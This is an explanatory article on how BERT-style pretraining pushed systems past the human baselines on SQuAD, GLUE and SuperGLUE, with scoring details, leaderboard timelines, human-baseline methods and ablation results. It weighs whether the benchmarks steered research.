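# How Pretraining Saturated GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD, and Whether It Shows That Benchmarks Do Not Drive Progress

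## The benchmarks, the pretraining recipe and the question of cause

In natural language processing, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers and a rule for scoring a system's responses. Most benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by score. Of the four benchmarks discussed here, SQuAD 1.1 (2016) and SQuAD 2.0 (2018) test reading comprehension, while GLUE (April 2018) and SuperGLUE (May 2019) each combine results from several language tasks into one score. For all four, researchers measured a human baseline, which is the score human annotators obtained by a stated procedure and not an upper limit on human performance.

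Between 2018 and early 2021, AI systems reached or passed all of those baselines, several of them within months of one another. Most of these systems followed one recipe, in which developers trained a large neural network on unlabelled text (pretraining) and then on the labelled examples of each task (fine-tuning). A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score at or above the human baseline, or so near the maximum that the scores no longer separate them.

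People now cite the episode as evidence in a dispute over whether publishing AI benchmarks speeds up AI capabilities. One argument is that benchmarks only measure progress and do not drive it, since a method that nobody designed for any one of these tests beat all of them. This argument requires both that general methods produced the gains and that those methods would have arrived on the same schedule if nobody had published the benchmarks. Evidence for the first claim is much easier to find than evidence for the second.

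### SQuAD

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*) from 536 English Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers took one paragraph at a time, wrote up to five questions about it, and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each. The web form disabled copying and pasting to discourage questions that repeated the paragraph's wording. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs, almost a hundred times as many as in earlier hand-labelled reading comprehension datasets, which had been too small to train models that need a lot of data.

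A system receives a paragraph and a question, with no answer choices, and must return a span, an unbroken run of words from the paragraph. In one item, the paragraph defines precipitation as water vapour that condenses and "falls under gravity", the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the correct span is "gravity".

SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles *a*, *an* and *the*. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words:

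- precision = shared words ÷ words in the system's answer
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough". Without the article, the reference has four words, including both of the system's. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, while EM is 0. Each test question has at least three reference answers. The scorer takes the highest F1 among them and averages these scores over all questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues use the monsoon example to show how two human annotators typically disagree, so EM in particular penalises people as well as machines for where they start or end a phrase.

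By 2018 some systems had already passed the human EM score. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) attributed part of that success to the guarantee that every paragraph contained the answer. A system could pick the span that looked most related to the question without checking that the text supported it. For SQuAD 2.0 they paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer but that each have a plausible wrong answer in the text. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, right after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The correct response to "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" is to abstain, because the paragraph never names the treaty.

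Abstaining on an unanswerable question scores 1 on both measures, and any other response scores 0. Since 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, a program that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9 without reading the text. A strong system from early 2018 scored an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 but only 66 on SQuAD 2.0, and the 66 is much weaker than it looks because always abstaining already scores 48.9.

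### GLUE and SuperGLUE

SQuAD tests a single task. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed *GLUE* so that a model built for only one task would not do well on it. They assembled its nine English tasks from datasets that researchers already used.

| GLUE task | A system receives | It must return | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | a sentence | grammatical or not | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
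| SST-2 | a sentence from a film review | positive or negative | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | two sentences from the news | same meaning or not | 3,700 | accuracy, F1 |
| STS-B | two sentences | similarity from 1 to 5 | 7,000 | two correlations |
| QQP | two questions from Quora | same meaning or not | 364,000 | accuracy, F1 |
| MNLI | a premise and a hypothesis | entailed, contradicted or neither | 393,000 | accuracy on familiar and on new genres |
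| QNLI | a question and a Wikipedia sentence | contains the answer or not | 105,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | a premise and a hypothesis | entailed or not | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | a sentence with a pronoun, and a version with the pronoun filled in | entailed or not | 634 | accuracy |

(F1 in this table is the classification measure, which balances precision and recall on the pairs that share a meaning. It has nothing to do with word overlap. Matthews correlation runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and GLUE multiplies it by 100.)

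In RTE, whether a hypothesis is labeled "entailed" depends on the premise alone. In one item, the premise reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44, and the hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The correct label is "not entailed" because nothing in the premise supports the hypothesis, even though the actor did have a riding accident.

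Entrants run their system on the test items and upload its answers to the GLUE website, which allows two submissions a day. The GLUE score is the unweighted mean of the nine task scores. Where a task has two metrics, the site averages those first:

GLUE = (CoLA + SST-2 + MRPC + STS-B + QQP + MNLI + QNLI + RTE + WNLI) ÷ 9

A gain of 9 points on one task therefore raises the GLUE score by 1 point, as much as a gain of 1 point on every task. RTE, with 2,500 training examples, counts as much as MNLI, with 393,000, so a researcher can raise the overall score by finding a trick for one small, awkward dataset. Between OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, two pretrained systems of 2018, the CoLA score rose from 45.4 to 60.5, which accounts for about 1.7 points of the difference in their GLUE scores.

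A year later, GLUE had little headroom left (the difference between the best system's score and the human baseline). For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) publicly called for harder tasks and received about 30 proposals. They discarded those with unsuitable licences or complicated formats, then tested people and a BERT-based system on the rest. Dropping the tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT left eight.

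| SuperGLUE task | A system receives | It must return | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | a passage and a question | yes or no | 9,427 |
| CB | a short text and a clause taken from it | entailed, contradicted or neither | 250 |
| COPA | a premise and two alternatives | the likelier cause or effect | 400 |
| MultiRC | a paragraph, a question and a list of answers | true or false for each answer | 5,100 |
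| ReCoRD | a news article and a sentence with a name blanked out | the missing name | 101,000 |
| RTE | a premise and a hypothesis | entailed or not | 2,500 |
| WiC | two sentences that share a word | same sense or not | 6,000 |
| WSC | a sentence with a marked pronoun and noun | same referent or not | 554 |

In one COPA item, the system is given the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to choose the cause from two alternatives, that the sun was rising or that somebody had cut the grass. SuperGLUE weights its eight tasks equally, as GLUE does with its own, so a gain of 8 points on one task raises the overall score by 1 point.

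The four benchmarks overlap. SQuAD 2.0 contains the questions of SQuAD 1.1. Wang and colleagues made GLUE's QNLI from SQuAD by pairing its questions with single sentences from the paragraphs. GLUE and SuperGLUE both include RTE, with the same data, and GLUE's WNLI and SuperGLUE's WSC are both versions of the older Winograd Schema Challenge. A single method that passes the human baselines on all four benchmarks is impressive, but the four results are not independent confirmations. BERT also partly determined the contents of SuperGLUE, which kept tasks on which BERT did badly.

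### The pretraining recipe

BERT is the clearest case of the recipe, and most of the later record-setting systems are variations on it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) started from a Transformer encoder, a neural network that turns a text into one vector, or list of numbers, per word piece. The vocabulary has 30,000 pieces, and rarer words are split into several. Each vector starts out encoding the piece and its position. Each layer of the network then recomputes every vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions, with weights calculated from the vectors themselves. By the last layer, the vector for "board" in "room and board" differs from the one in "nail a board across the window". The larger version of BERT has 24 layers and 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

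Pretraining gives those parameters their first useful values. A program picks 15% of the words in a text at random and replaces most of them with blanks. From "my dog is hairy", the network might get "my dog is" followed by a blank, and training adjusts the parameters to make "hairy" a more probable guess. Nobody has to label anything, because the original text supplies the answers. The program replaces a tenth of the picked words with random words and leaves another tenth unchanged, because blanks never occur in the benchmark tasks and a network that had only learned to fill them might do worse there.

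The blanks keep the word being predicted out of the network's input. The older way to train a language model is to have it predict each word from the words before it. That cannot work when the network uses the words on both sides, because the word to be predicted would leak into its own prediction through the other positions.

Devlin and colleagues added a second exercise, next-sentence prediction. The network receives two stretches of text and must judge whether the second followed the first in the original, as it did in half the pairs. Pretraining went over 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia about 40 times, which took four days on 64 of Google's specialised chips. It used no GLUE or SQuAD labels. However, SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, so the pretraining text probably contained many of them, without the questions.

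What remains is one small output layer per task. Every input begins with a special marker, and for a classification task the new layer reads only the marker's final vector, *C*. With *K* possible labels the layer is a table of weights *W* with *K* rows, and the label probabilities are

softmax(*CW*ᵀ),

where softmax is the function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For MNLI, with three labels and vectors of 1,024 numbers, that makes 3,072 new weights beside the 340 million that pretraining has already set.

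SQuAD needs two new vectors, *S* for the start of the answer and *E* for its end. If *T*ᵢ is the final vector of word *i*, the probability that the answer starts there is

*P*ᵢ = exp(*S*·*T*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*S*·*T*ⱼ),

and the same formula with *E* gives the end. The system returns the span from *i* to *j* with the highest *S*·*T*ᵢ + *E*·*T*ⱼ, provided *j* does not come before *i*. For SQuAD 2.0 it treats "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at the opening marker, and it abstains unless some real span beats that one by a set margin.

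Fine-tuning then trains the new layer and all the pretrained parameters together on the task's labelled examples, typically in a few passes. Starting from the pretrained network, anybody could reproduce any result in the paper within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a unit of four such chips. Pretraining took far more computation, but one run served every benchmark, so entering another leaderboard took very little more. This helps explain the years that followed. Devlin and colleagues reported record results on eleven tasks in a single paper.

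BERT had two close predecessors, ELMo and GPT. The three differ in which surrounding words they use and in how they are applied to tasks after pretraining. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which runs one recurrent network left to right and another right to left. Their weights are then frozen, and their internal states become extra input to an existing task-specific model. GPT is a single Transformer trained to predict each word from the words to its left, and its developers fine-tuned the whole model for each task. BERT keeps GPT's fine-tuning but uses the words on both sides of each word at once.

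### Three accounts of the cause

The causal question is what raised the scores, and whether they would have risen as they did if nobody had published the benchmarks. Three explanations are possible.

One explanation credits only general methods, meaning techniques that raise scores on many tasks without being designed for any one of them. On this view, bigger networks, more text and better pretraining objectives would have raised scores on any sensible test of English, and these four tests happened to be the ones in use. The small output layers support this explanation. Before pretraining took over, teams competing on SQuAD built elaborate networks to model how the question and passage related, and BERT outscored them with only two vectors added for the task.

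Another explanation is benchmark-specific engineering, work that raises the score on one benchmark and does little or nothing outside it. BERT's own SQuAD 1.1 entry was modestly tuned for the competition. Because rival entries could use any public data, Devlin and colleagues first fine-tuned on another question-answering dataset, TriviaQA, and for their best score they combined seven networks. They reported that the TriviaQA step added only 0.1 to 0.4 points of F1 and that BERT would have beaten all existing systems without it. Other entrants relied more on such measures.

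The remaining account, directional influence, is that the benchmarks affected which general methods researchers built, published and adopted. BERT offers hints of this too. The paper justified next-sentence prediction by the needs of question answering and natural language inference, the kind of task that MNLI and RTE represent. It also argued for two-sided context partly on the ground that left-to-right reading could be very harmful in question answering. Both choices shaped the pretrained network itself, which anyone could then use for any purpose. But these are only hints, because question answering and inference were established research problems long before SQuAD and GLUE, and a designer could care about them without caring about a leaderboard.

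Benchmark-specific engineering and directional influence are both forms of steering, meaning any effect a benchmark has on what researchers work on. The three accounts can all be partly true, and apparently all were for a single paper. Looking back on GLUE's first year, Wang and colleagues credited the gains to better architectures and to growing model capacity, computing power and data. They also took the amount of research "aimed at the challenges posed by GLUE" as proof that the benchmark was useful. They had some stake in the second claim because they built GLUE, but it does not conflict with the first.

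A leaderboard records little more than systems, dates and scores, so it can look the same whether progress came from general methods alone or benchmarks also influenced the direction of research. Suppose Google would have released BERT in 2018 even if GLUE and SQuAD had never existed. The tables would show one pretrained network with gains on nearly every task. They would show the same thing if BERT's developers had preferred masking to left-to-right prediction because SQuAD rewarded it, or if other laboratories had adopted BERT over a rival because of its GLUE score. GLUE's design makes the two explanations even harder to tell apart, because its builders wanted it to favour models that share knowledge across tasks. If it had steered the field as they hoped, general methods would also have filled the top of the leaderboard.

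A leaderboard full of general methods is therefore evidence against benchmark-specific engineering as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the benchmarks influenced the choice of methods. Experimenters can look for signs of engineering for one test, for example by checking whether gains vanish on fresh data or on other tasks. Evidence of influence on the choice of methods has to come from what developers wrote about their choices, progress on tasks that had no prominent benchmark, and the order of events. Peters and colleagues posted the ELMo paper in February 2018, two months before GLUE appeared, so GLUE cannot have prompted ELMo. SQuAD could have, because it was already well over a year old when they took first place on its leaderboard in November 2017.

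## When each benchmark reached the human baseline

Systems first passed the human exact-match (EM) score on SQuAD 1.1 in about January 2018, about nine months before Google released BERT. They reached the human baseline on GLUE by early July 2019, on SQuAD 2.0 during 2019 and on SuperGLUE in January 2021. This took less than 15 months from publication for GLUE and 20 months for SuperGLUE, which its builders designed to be harder.

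### SQuAD 1.1

| Date | System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | logistic regression model published with the dataset | – | 51.0 |
| about January 2018 | first entries above the human EM | above 82.3 | – |
| 2018 | nlnet, the best entry without BERT (ensemble) | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| late 2018 | BERT with TriviaQA (one network) | 85.1 | 91.8 |
| late 2018 | BERT with TriviaQA (ensemble of seven) | 87.4 | 93.2 |
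| by December 2019 | XLNet (one network) | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| | Human baseline | 82.3 | 91.2 |

An ensemble combines the answers of several separately trained networks, which in BERT's case added 1.4 points of F1.

On SQuAD 1.1, nlnet was already above the human baseline on both measures when BERT arrived. Devlin and colleagues reported BERT's result as a gain of 1.5 points over nlnet's F1 of 91.7, so nlnet held the record at the time. BERT widened the lead over the human F1 from 0.5 points to 2.0.

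An entry without BERT could still have used pretraining. An ELMo system had led this leaderboard in late 2017, and any team could build on it. Devlin and colleagues also noted that the top entries had no up-to-date public descriptions, so outsiders cannot tell how much pretrained material they contained. Still, teams reached the human baseline on this dataset before anyone had BERT-style pretraining, mostly with elaborate networks built for the dataset. BERT-style pretraining later dominated the other three leaderboards, but it does not explain this crossing.

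### SQuAD 2.0

| Date | System | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | best entry without BERT (one network) | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| late 2018 | BERT (one network) | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| by December 2019 | RoBERTa (one network) | 86.8 | 89.8 |
| by December 2019 | XLNet (one network) | 87.9 | 90.7 |
| June 2021 | IE-Net (ensemble) | 90.9 | 93.2 |
| | Human baseline | 86.8 | 89.5 |

BERT raised scores a lot on this test but still fell 6.4 F1 points short of the human score. In May 2019, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, described models built on BERT as extremely close to human performance on it. By 14 December, two single models, RoBERTa and XLNet, had passed the human F1. RoBERTa was Facebook's version of BERT, trained longer on more data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Google pretrained XLNet to predict the words of a text in many different orders. The leaderboard scores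 in *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) give only the latest possible date, and an ensemble may well have passed the human score months earlier.

RoBERTa scored above the human baseline on F1 but about a hundredth of a point below it on EM (86.820 against 86.831). Scores kept rising after that, and by June 2021 the top entry on Stanford University's leaderboard had an F1 almost 4 points above the human score.

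### GLUE

| Date | System | GLUE score | Headroom left |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | ELMo-based model, trained separately for each task | 66.5 | 20.6 |
| April 2018 | ELMo-based model, trained on all nine tasks together | 70.0 | 17.1 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | 14.3 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 | 6.6 |
| May 2019 | MT-DNN | 83.9 | 3.2 |
| early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | none (1.3 above) |
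| | Human baseline | 87.1 | |

Papers give different starting scores for GLUE. Nangia and Bowman put the score at launch at 70.0, whereas Wang and colleagues, in the SuperGLUE paper, compared later systems with 66.5. Both numbers come from the original GLUE paper, in which Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network in two ways. The network used ELMo's pretrained features and an attention mechanism, which lets it compare words across two sentences. Training on each task separately gave a score of 66.5, and training on all nine together gave 70.0.

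GPT scored 6.3 points above the lower figure and 2.8 above the higher one, which had been the best score until then. The lower figure is the fairer comparison for GPT and BERT, because their developers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task.

BERT's reported GLUE score also varies slightly. It is 80.5 in most sources, 80.2 in the SuperGLUE paper, and 82.1 when Devlin and colleagues exclude the WNLI task from the average.

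MT-DNN, which Nangia and Bowman call BigBird, is BERT fine-tuned jointly on several tasks. XLNet then passed the human average on GLUE, but it needed a very large gain on the tiny WNLI dataset to do so, and it scored above people on only four of the nine tasks.

### SuperGLUE

| Date | System | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | average of word vectors, ignoring word order | 44.3 |
| May 2019 | BERT | 69.0 |
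| May 2019 | BERT++ | 71.5 |
| by November 2019 | RoBERTa | above BERT, below T5 |
| by November 2019 | T5 | below 89.8 |
| January 2021 | T5 + Meena | above 89.8 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.3 |
| | Human baseline | 89.8 |

BERT++ is BERT with intermediate training, meaning it was fine-tuned on a large related labelled dataset before the target task. It scored 18.3 points below the human baseline.

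That gap arose partly because Wang and colleagues left out tasks on which BERT came too close to people. One was PAWS-Wiki, which tests whether two sentences with much the same words mean the same thing. BERT's accuracy on it was 91.9%, against 84% for their crowdworkers. On another task that they dropped, people led by only 6 points. The starting gap therefore shows how far BERT trailed people on tasks selected for being hard for it, not on language tasks in general. A different selection from the same proposals would have started with a much smaller gap.

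Most of the gap closed quickly. Bowman's November 2019 slides, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, show RoBERTa above BERT and T5 above RoBERTa, with human crowdworkers still ahead. T5 was a larger model from Google, which had also trained it on many labelled tasks. Closing the rest of the gap took another fourteen months. In January 2021 VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's DeBERTa and Google's T5 + Meena were the first systems to pass the human baseline. The DeBERTa entry had 1.5 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the larger version of BERT, and Microsoft had pretrained it with the same fill-in-the-blank exercise. Google had not yet explained what was new in its entry.

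Bowman, who had helped build both GLUE and SuperGLUE, told VentureBeat that he saw no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect more than a small amount of further progress. The AI Index (2021), Stanford's yearly survey of the field, cited models passing the human baseline as a sign that progress in language processing had begun to outpace its tests.

### How much headroom BERT closed in one step

On GLUE, GPT left 14.3 points between the best published pretrained system and the human baseline. BERT gained 7.7 of them:

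(80.5 − 72.8) ÷ (87.1 − 72.8) = 7.7 ÷ 14.3 ≈ 54%

On SQuAD 2.0 the same calculation, against the best entry that did not use BERT, gives

(83.1 − 78.0) ÷ (89.5 − 78.0) = 5.1 ÷ 11.5 ≈ 44%

On SQuAD 1.1 there was no headroom left to close.

A single pretrained network thus closed about half of the gap to the human baseline on two very different tests within weeks. On GLUE, BERT beat GPT on all eight tasks that Devlin and colleagues report, by margins from 1.8 points on QQP to 15.1 on CoLA, so the gain could not have come from a trick aimed at one dataset. CoLA and RTE, which both have small training sets, together contributed about 3.2 points of the 7.7-point average gain, which makes the average overstate the typical improvement.

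The GLUE percentage is based on a human score that Nangia and Bowman published in 2019, after BERT's entry. The original GLUE paper had a human score only for a separate diagnostic set, so BERT's developers had no human GLUE score to aim at. Both versions of SQuAD, however, came with a human score from the start.

### Where the human scores came from

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers with no special expertise. For each GLUE task, workers read brief instructions and labelled 20 practice examples. The researchers turned away anyone who got less than 65% right, but this was a weak filter because workers could look at the correct answers and then change their own. Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test items (145 for WNLI). The majority label counted as the human answer, except in STS-B, where the researchers averaged the five similarity ratings. GLUE's organisers scored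 the results privately against the hidden test labels.

The table below averages the two metrics where a task has two.

| GLUE task | Human | Human, unanimous items only | BERT | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 83.6 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 91.9 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 96.8 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 81.8 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 98.9 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
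| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.1 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 97.4 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 97.5 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Average | 87.1 | 93.7 | 80.5 | 83.9 |

For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues took the human scores on WiC, MultiRC, ReCoRD and RTE from earlier papers, with the RTE score coming from Nangia and Bowman. For the other four tasks they hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker could practise on up to 30 examples, and only those who completed at least five and scored at or above the median went on to the test items. Five workers labelled each of 100 test items per task, or the whole test set for WSC, and the majority label again counted as the human answer. Excluding workers who scored below the median makes this baseline somewhat harder to beat than GLUE's.

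The human baselines for SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 were measured differently. For SQuAD 1.1, Rajpurkar and colleagues already had several people's answers to each test question, so they scored one of those answers against the others. The baseline is therefore the score of a single crowdworker. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang collected several new answers per question and took the majority, and they remarked that the older method probably understated how accurate people are. The published human F1 for SQuAD 1.1 also varies. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave it as 86.8 in 2016, while later tables have 91.2, so a system with an F1 of 90 would exceed the human baseline only by the earlier figure.

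### Why crossing the baseline is weak evidence of understanding

BERT's largest lead over people on GLUE is on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. BERT had 364,000 labelled pairs to learn from, while the workers had 20. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels in the dataset. Someone with a sensible idea of what counts as the same question will lose points wherever Quora's labels follow a different convention, but a system with enough examples can learn that convention. Part of BERT's lead therefore comes from having learned how Quora labelled its data.

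Nangia and Bowman also fine-tuned BERT on less data to test how much the examples mattered. Its GLUE score was 75.8 with at most 5,000 examples per task, 70.7 with 1,000 and 68.5 with 500. That last score was 18.6 points below that of the workers, who had practised on 20. The workers had a lifetime of English behind them, but BERT had been pretrained on 3.3 billion words, so a lack of exposure to English does not explain why it needed so many more examples. When a model has had far more task training than people, matching their score is weak evidence that it understands as well as they do.

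The baseline also depends on which people and items it includes. Five linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 on CoLA in an earlier study, while the crowdworkers scored 66.4. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, the human average rose from 87.1 to 93.7. BERT's rose from 80.5 to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This comparison favors people because it discards the items on which they disagreed. Still, if those items were simply harder or mislabelled, BERT should have gained as much as people did, and it didn't. Some of the apparent human error in the 87.1 is confusion about what the task's labels mean. Nangia and Bowman called 87.1 a conservative estimate, and XLNet passed it by only 1.3 points.

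DeBERTa's margin on SuperGLUE was smaller still, at half a point. On BoolQ the human score of 89.0 comes from 100 items, and a sample of that size has a standard error of about 3 points. If the true human score on BoolQ were 4 points higher, the overall baseline would rise by half a point and the lead would vanish. (The machine's score is less noisy, since it covers the full test set.)

Finally, a model's average score can exceed the human average even when people remain well ahead on some tasks. When Bowman gave his talk in November 2019, T5 was above the human baseline on GLUE but still 6 points behind people on SuperGLUE's Winograd task. The gap was 10 points on a diagnostic set that linguists and other experts had written to test particular features of language. The set's section on prepositional phrases pairs "I ate pizza with some friends" with "I ate some friends". The second sentence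 doesn't follow from the first, although "I ate olives" does follow from "I ate pizza with olives". Bowman concluded, "We clearly haven't solved NLU" (natural language understanding). Microsoft's researchers likewise wrote that DeBERTa was by no means at the human level.

BERT and its successors were still enormously better than the systems of early 2018, whatever the human score was. The human baselines are useful as fixed points for dating that improvement, but reaching one is poor evidence that a system reads as a person does.

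### What the scores leave out about cause

Each row in these tables is a whole system, and consecutive rows usually differ in several ways. The GLUE score rose by 7.9 points from BERT to XLNet. Yang and colleagues had changed the pretraining exercise and the network design, and had used roughly ten times as much text. Their leaderboard entry also combined several networks, while BERT's used one per task. The 7.9 points include the effects of all these changes and the WNLI jump, so the total doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better general method and how much from leaderboard tactics.

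The leaderboards also don't show how much work went into a score. Devlin and colleagues sent GLUE's server a single submission for each of BERT's two sizes. The rules allowed two submissions a day, so another team could have submitted repeatedly and kept its best result, and the public table would look the same. Whether any system reached the human baseline on SQuAD 1.1 before BERT depends on nlnet, and its team had published no current description of the system. Working out how much of a gain came from text, network size, training exercise or work on the test itself requires experiments that change one of them at a time.

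## Controlled experiments on where the gains came from

Pretraining raised scores more than any other factor researchers have isolated. In one comparison of the same network with and without it, pretraining added 17 points on GLUE, 18 on SuperGLUE and 31 points of exact match on SQuAD 1.1. Larger networks and longer training account for most of the later gains. But the systems that reached the human baselines had also trained on the benchmarks' own labelled examples, and pretrained systems scored much lower with only a few of them.

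The evidence comes mostly from ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component of a system and measure how much the score drops. Researchers usually run them on development sets, which are labelled examples set aside for comparing versions of a model, so many of the scores below differ slightly from those on the leaderboards.

### The same network with and without pretraining

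*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, has the most direct comparison of training with and without pretraining. The researchers' baseline network had 220 million parameters in two Transformer stacks, one to read the input and the other to write the answer as text. They pretrained one copy to fill in blanks in about 34 billion word pieces of web text and left another with random starting values. Then they trained both on the labelled examples for the same number of steps.

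| Test | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 66.22 | 83.28 | 17.06 |
| SuperGLUE | 53.04 | 71.36 | 18.32 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (EM) | 50.31 | 80.88 | 30.57 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 24.04 | 27.65 | 3.61 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 39.77 | 39.82 | 0.05 |

(BLEU measures how closely a translation matches reference translations.)

Chance cannot explain the first three gains, because the scores of ten copies of the model, pretrained from different random starts, had standard deviations below half a point. Pretraining gives no gain on English to French translation, which has a very large labelled training set. It helps most where labelled examples are scarce, as they are in most GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks.

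The 31-point gain on SQuAD measures how much pretraining helps a large generic network, but it overstates what pretraining added to the field. Such a network does poorly when trained on SQuAD alone, and nobody in 2018 would have entered one. It could not compete with the specialised networks that teams had been designing. The nlnet ensemble, for example, had an EM of 86.0 without BERT, though it may have contained some pretrained parts.

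Training on labelled data can also produce part of the gain. In another version, the researchers first trained the network on labelled examples from all their tasks together, including translation and summarisation, instead of on unlabelled text. After fine-tuning, it scored 79.93 on GLUE and 65.36 on SuperGLUE, achieving about 80% and 67% of the gains from ordinary pretraining.

### How much text, and which text

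The T5 researchers also pretrained the network on smaller samples of text, repeating them more often to keep the total amount of pretraining constant.

| Distinct word pieces | Repetitions | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD 1.1 (EM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | none | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.87 | 72.03 | 80.97 |
| 134 million | 256 | 82.62 | 69.97 | 79.78 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.55 | 64.76 | 76.27 |
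| 8 million | 4,096 | 76.34 | 59.29 | 70.92 |
| no pretraining | – | 66.22 | 53.04 | 50.31 |

A network pretrained on just eight million word pieces, roughly the text of sixty novels, got 59% of the full gain on GLUE and 67% on SQuAD, but only 34% on SuperGLUE. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the fill-in-the-blank training itself and doesn't require a large corpus.

*Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) goes further by pretraining each model only on the text of the task's own dataset, then fine-tuning it as usual. On 7 of 10 datasets, these models beat standard models pretrained on large text collections. Pretraining on one dataset also helped with others, and in 88% of cases it brought more than half the gain of a standard pretrained model.

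These results are evidence against the idea that pretrained systems did well mainly because they had absorbed a lot of information about the world. They are still consistent with the view that the gains came from a general method, because a training task that helps on unrelated datasets is not tailored to one of them.

The kind of text still matters. Pretraining T5 on BERT's mixture of Wikipedia and books instead of web text raised its SuperGLUE score from 71.36 to 73.24. Almost all of that gain came from MultiRC, which draws more of its paragraphs from fiction than from any other source. Exact match on MultiRC rose from 25.78 to 50.93. Pretraining on news text similarly raised exact match on ReCoRD, which uses news articles, from 68.16 to 73.72.

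A developer can thus favour a benchmark through the choice of pretraining text, without using its labels. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) is a mild case. Its 160 gigabytes of pretraining text came from five collections, one of which was 31 gigabytes of web text that other researchers had filtered to match the story-like style of Winograd schemas, the puzzles behind WNLI and WSC.

### Reading in both directions

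Devlin and colleagues ran their ablations on the smaller version of BERT, which has 110 million parameters, the same as GPT. They first removed next-sentence prediction, then also replaced the fill-in-the-blank exercise with GPT's left-to-right prediction, keeping the text and the fine-tuning the same.

| Version | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smaller BERT | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
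| no next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| also left to right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| left to right, with an added two-way layer | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

Using a left-to-right model lowered the score by 10.1 points on SQuAD and 9.0 on MRPC, but by less than 2 on each of the other tasks. Most of the SQuAD drop occurred because BERT finds the start and end of an answer from each word's final vector, which in a left-to-right network carries no information about later words. To compensate, Devlin and colleagues added a small bidirectional recurrent network that had not been pretrained, and this recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points. The remaining 3 points are a better estimate of how much bidirectional pretraining contributed on SQuAD.

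BERT's ablation changed both the direction of reading and the training task at once. The T5 paper separates them by using a network that reads a passage in both directions and then predicts its continuation one word at a time. The three networks below have the same number of parameters and require about the same amount of computation.

| Reads the input | Pretraining exercise | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD 1.1 (EM) |
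|---|---|---|---|---|
| left to right | predicting what comes next | 73.78 | 56.51 | 53.81 |
| both directions | predicting what comes next | 79.68 | 64.86 | 76.87 |
| both directions | filling in blanks | 81.82 | 68.11 | 78.94 |

Two-way reading added 23 points on SQuAD and 6 on GLUE, and filling in blanks added about 2 more on each. Devlin and colleagues were right that two-way reading helps, but most of the benefit did not depend on filling in blanks, the exercise they invented to make two-way reading possible.

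### Next-sentence prediction

Devlin and colleagues added next-sentence prediction to help with question answering and inference. In their ablation, removing it lowered the score by 3.5 points on QNLI and by about half a point each on MNLI and SQuAD.

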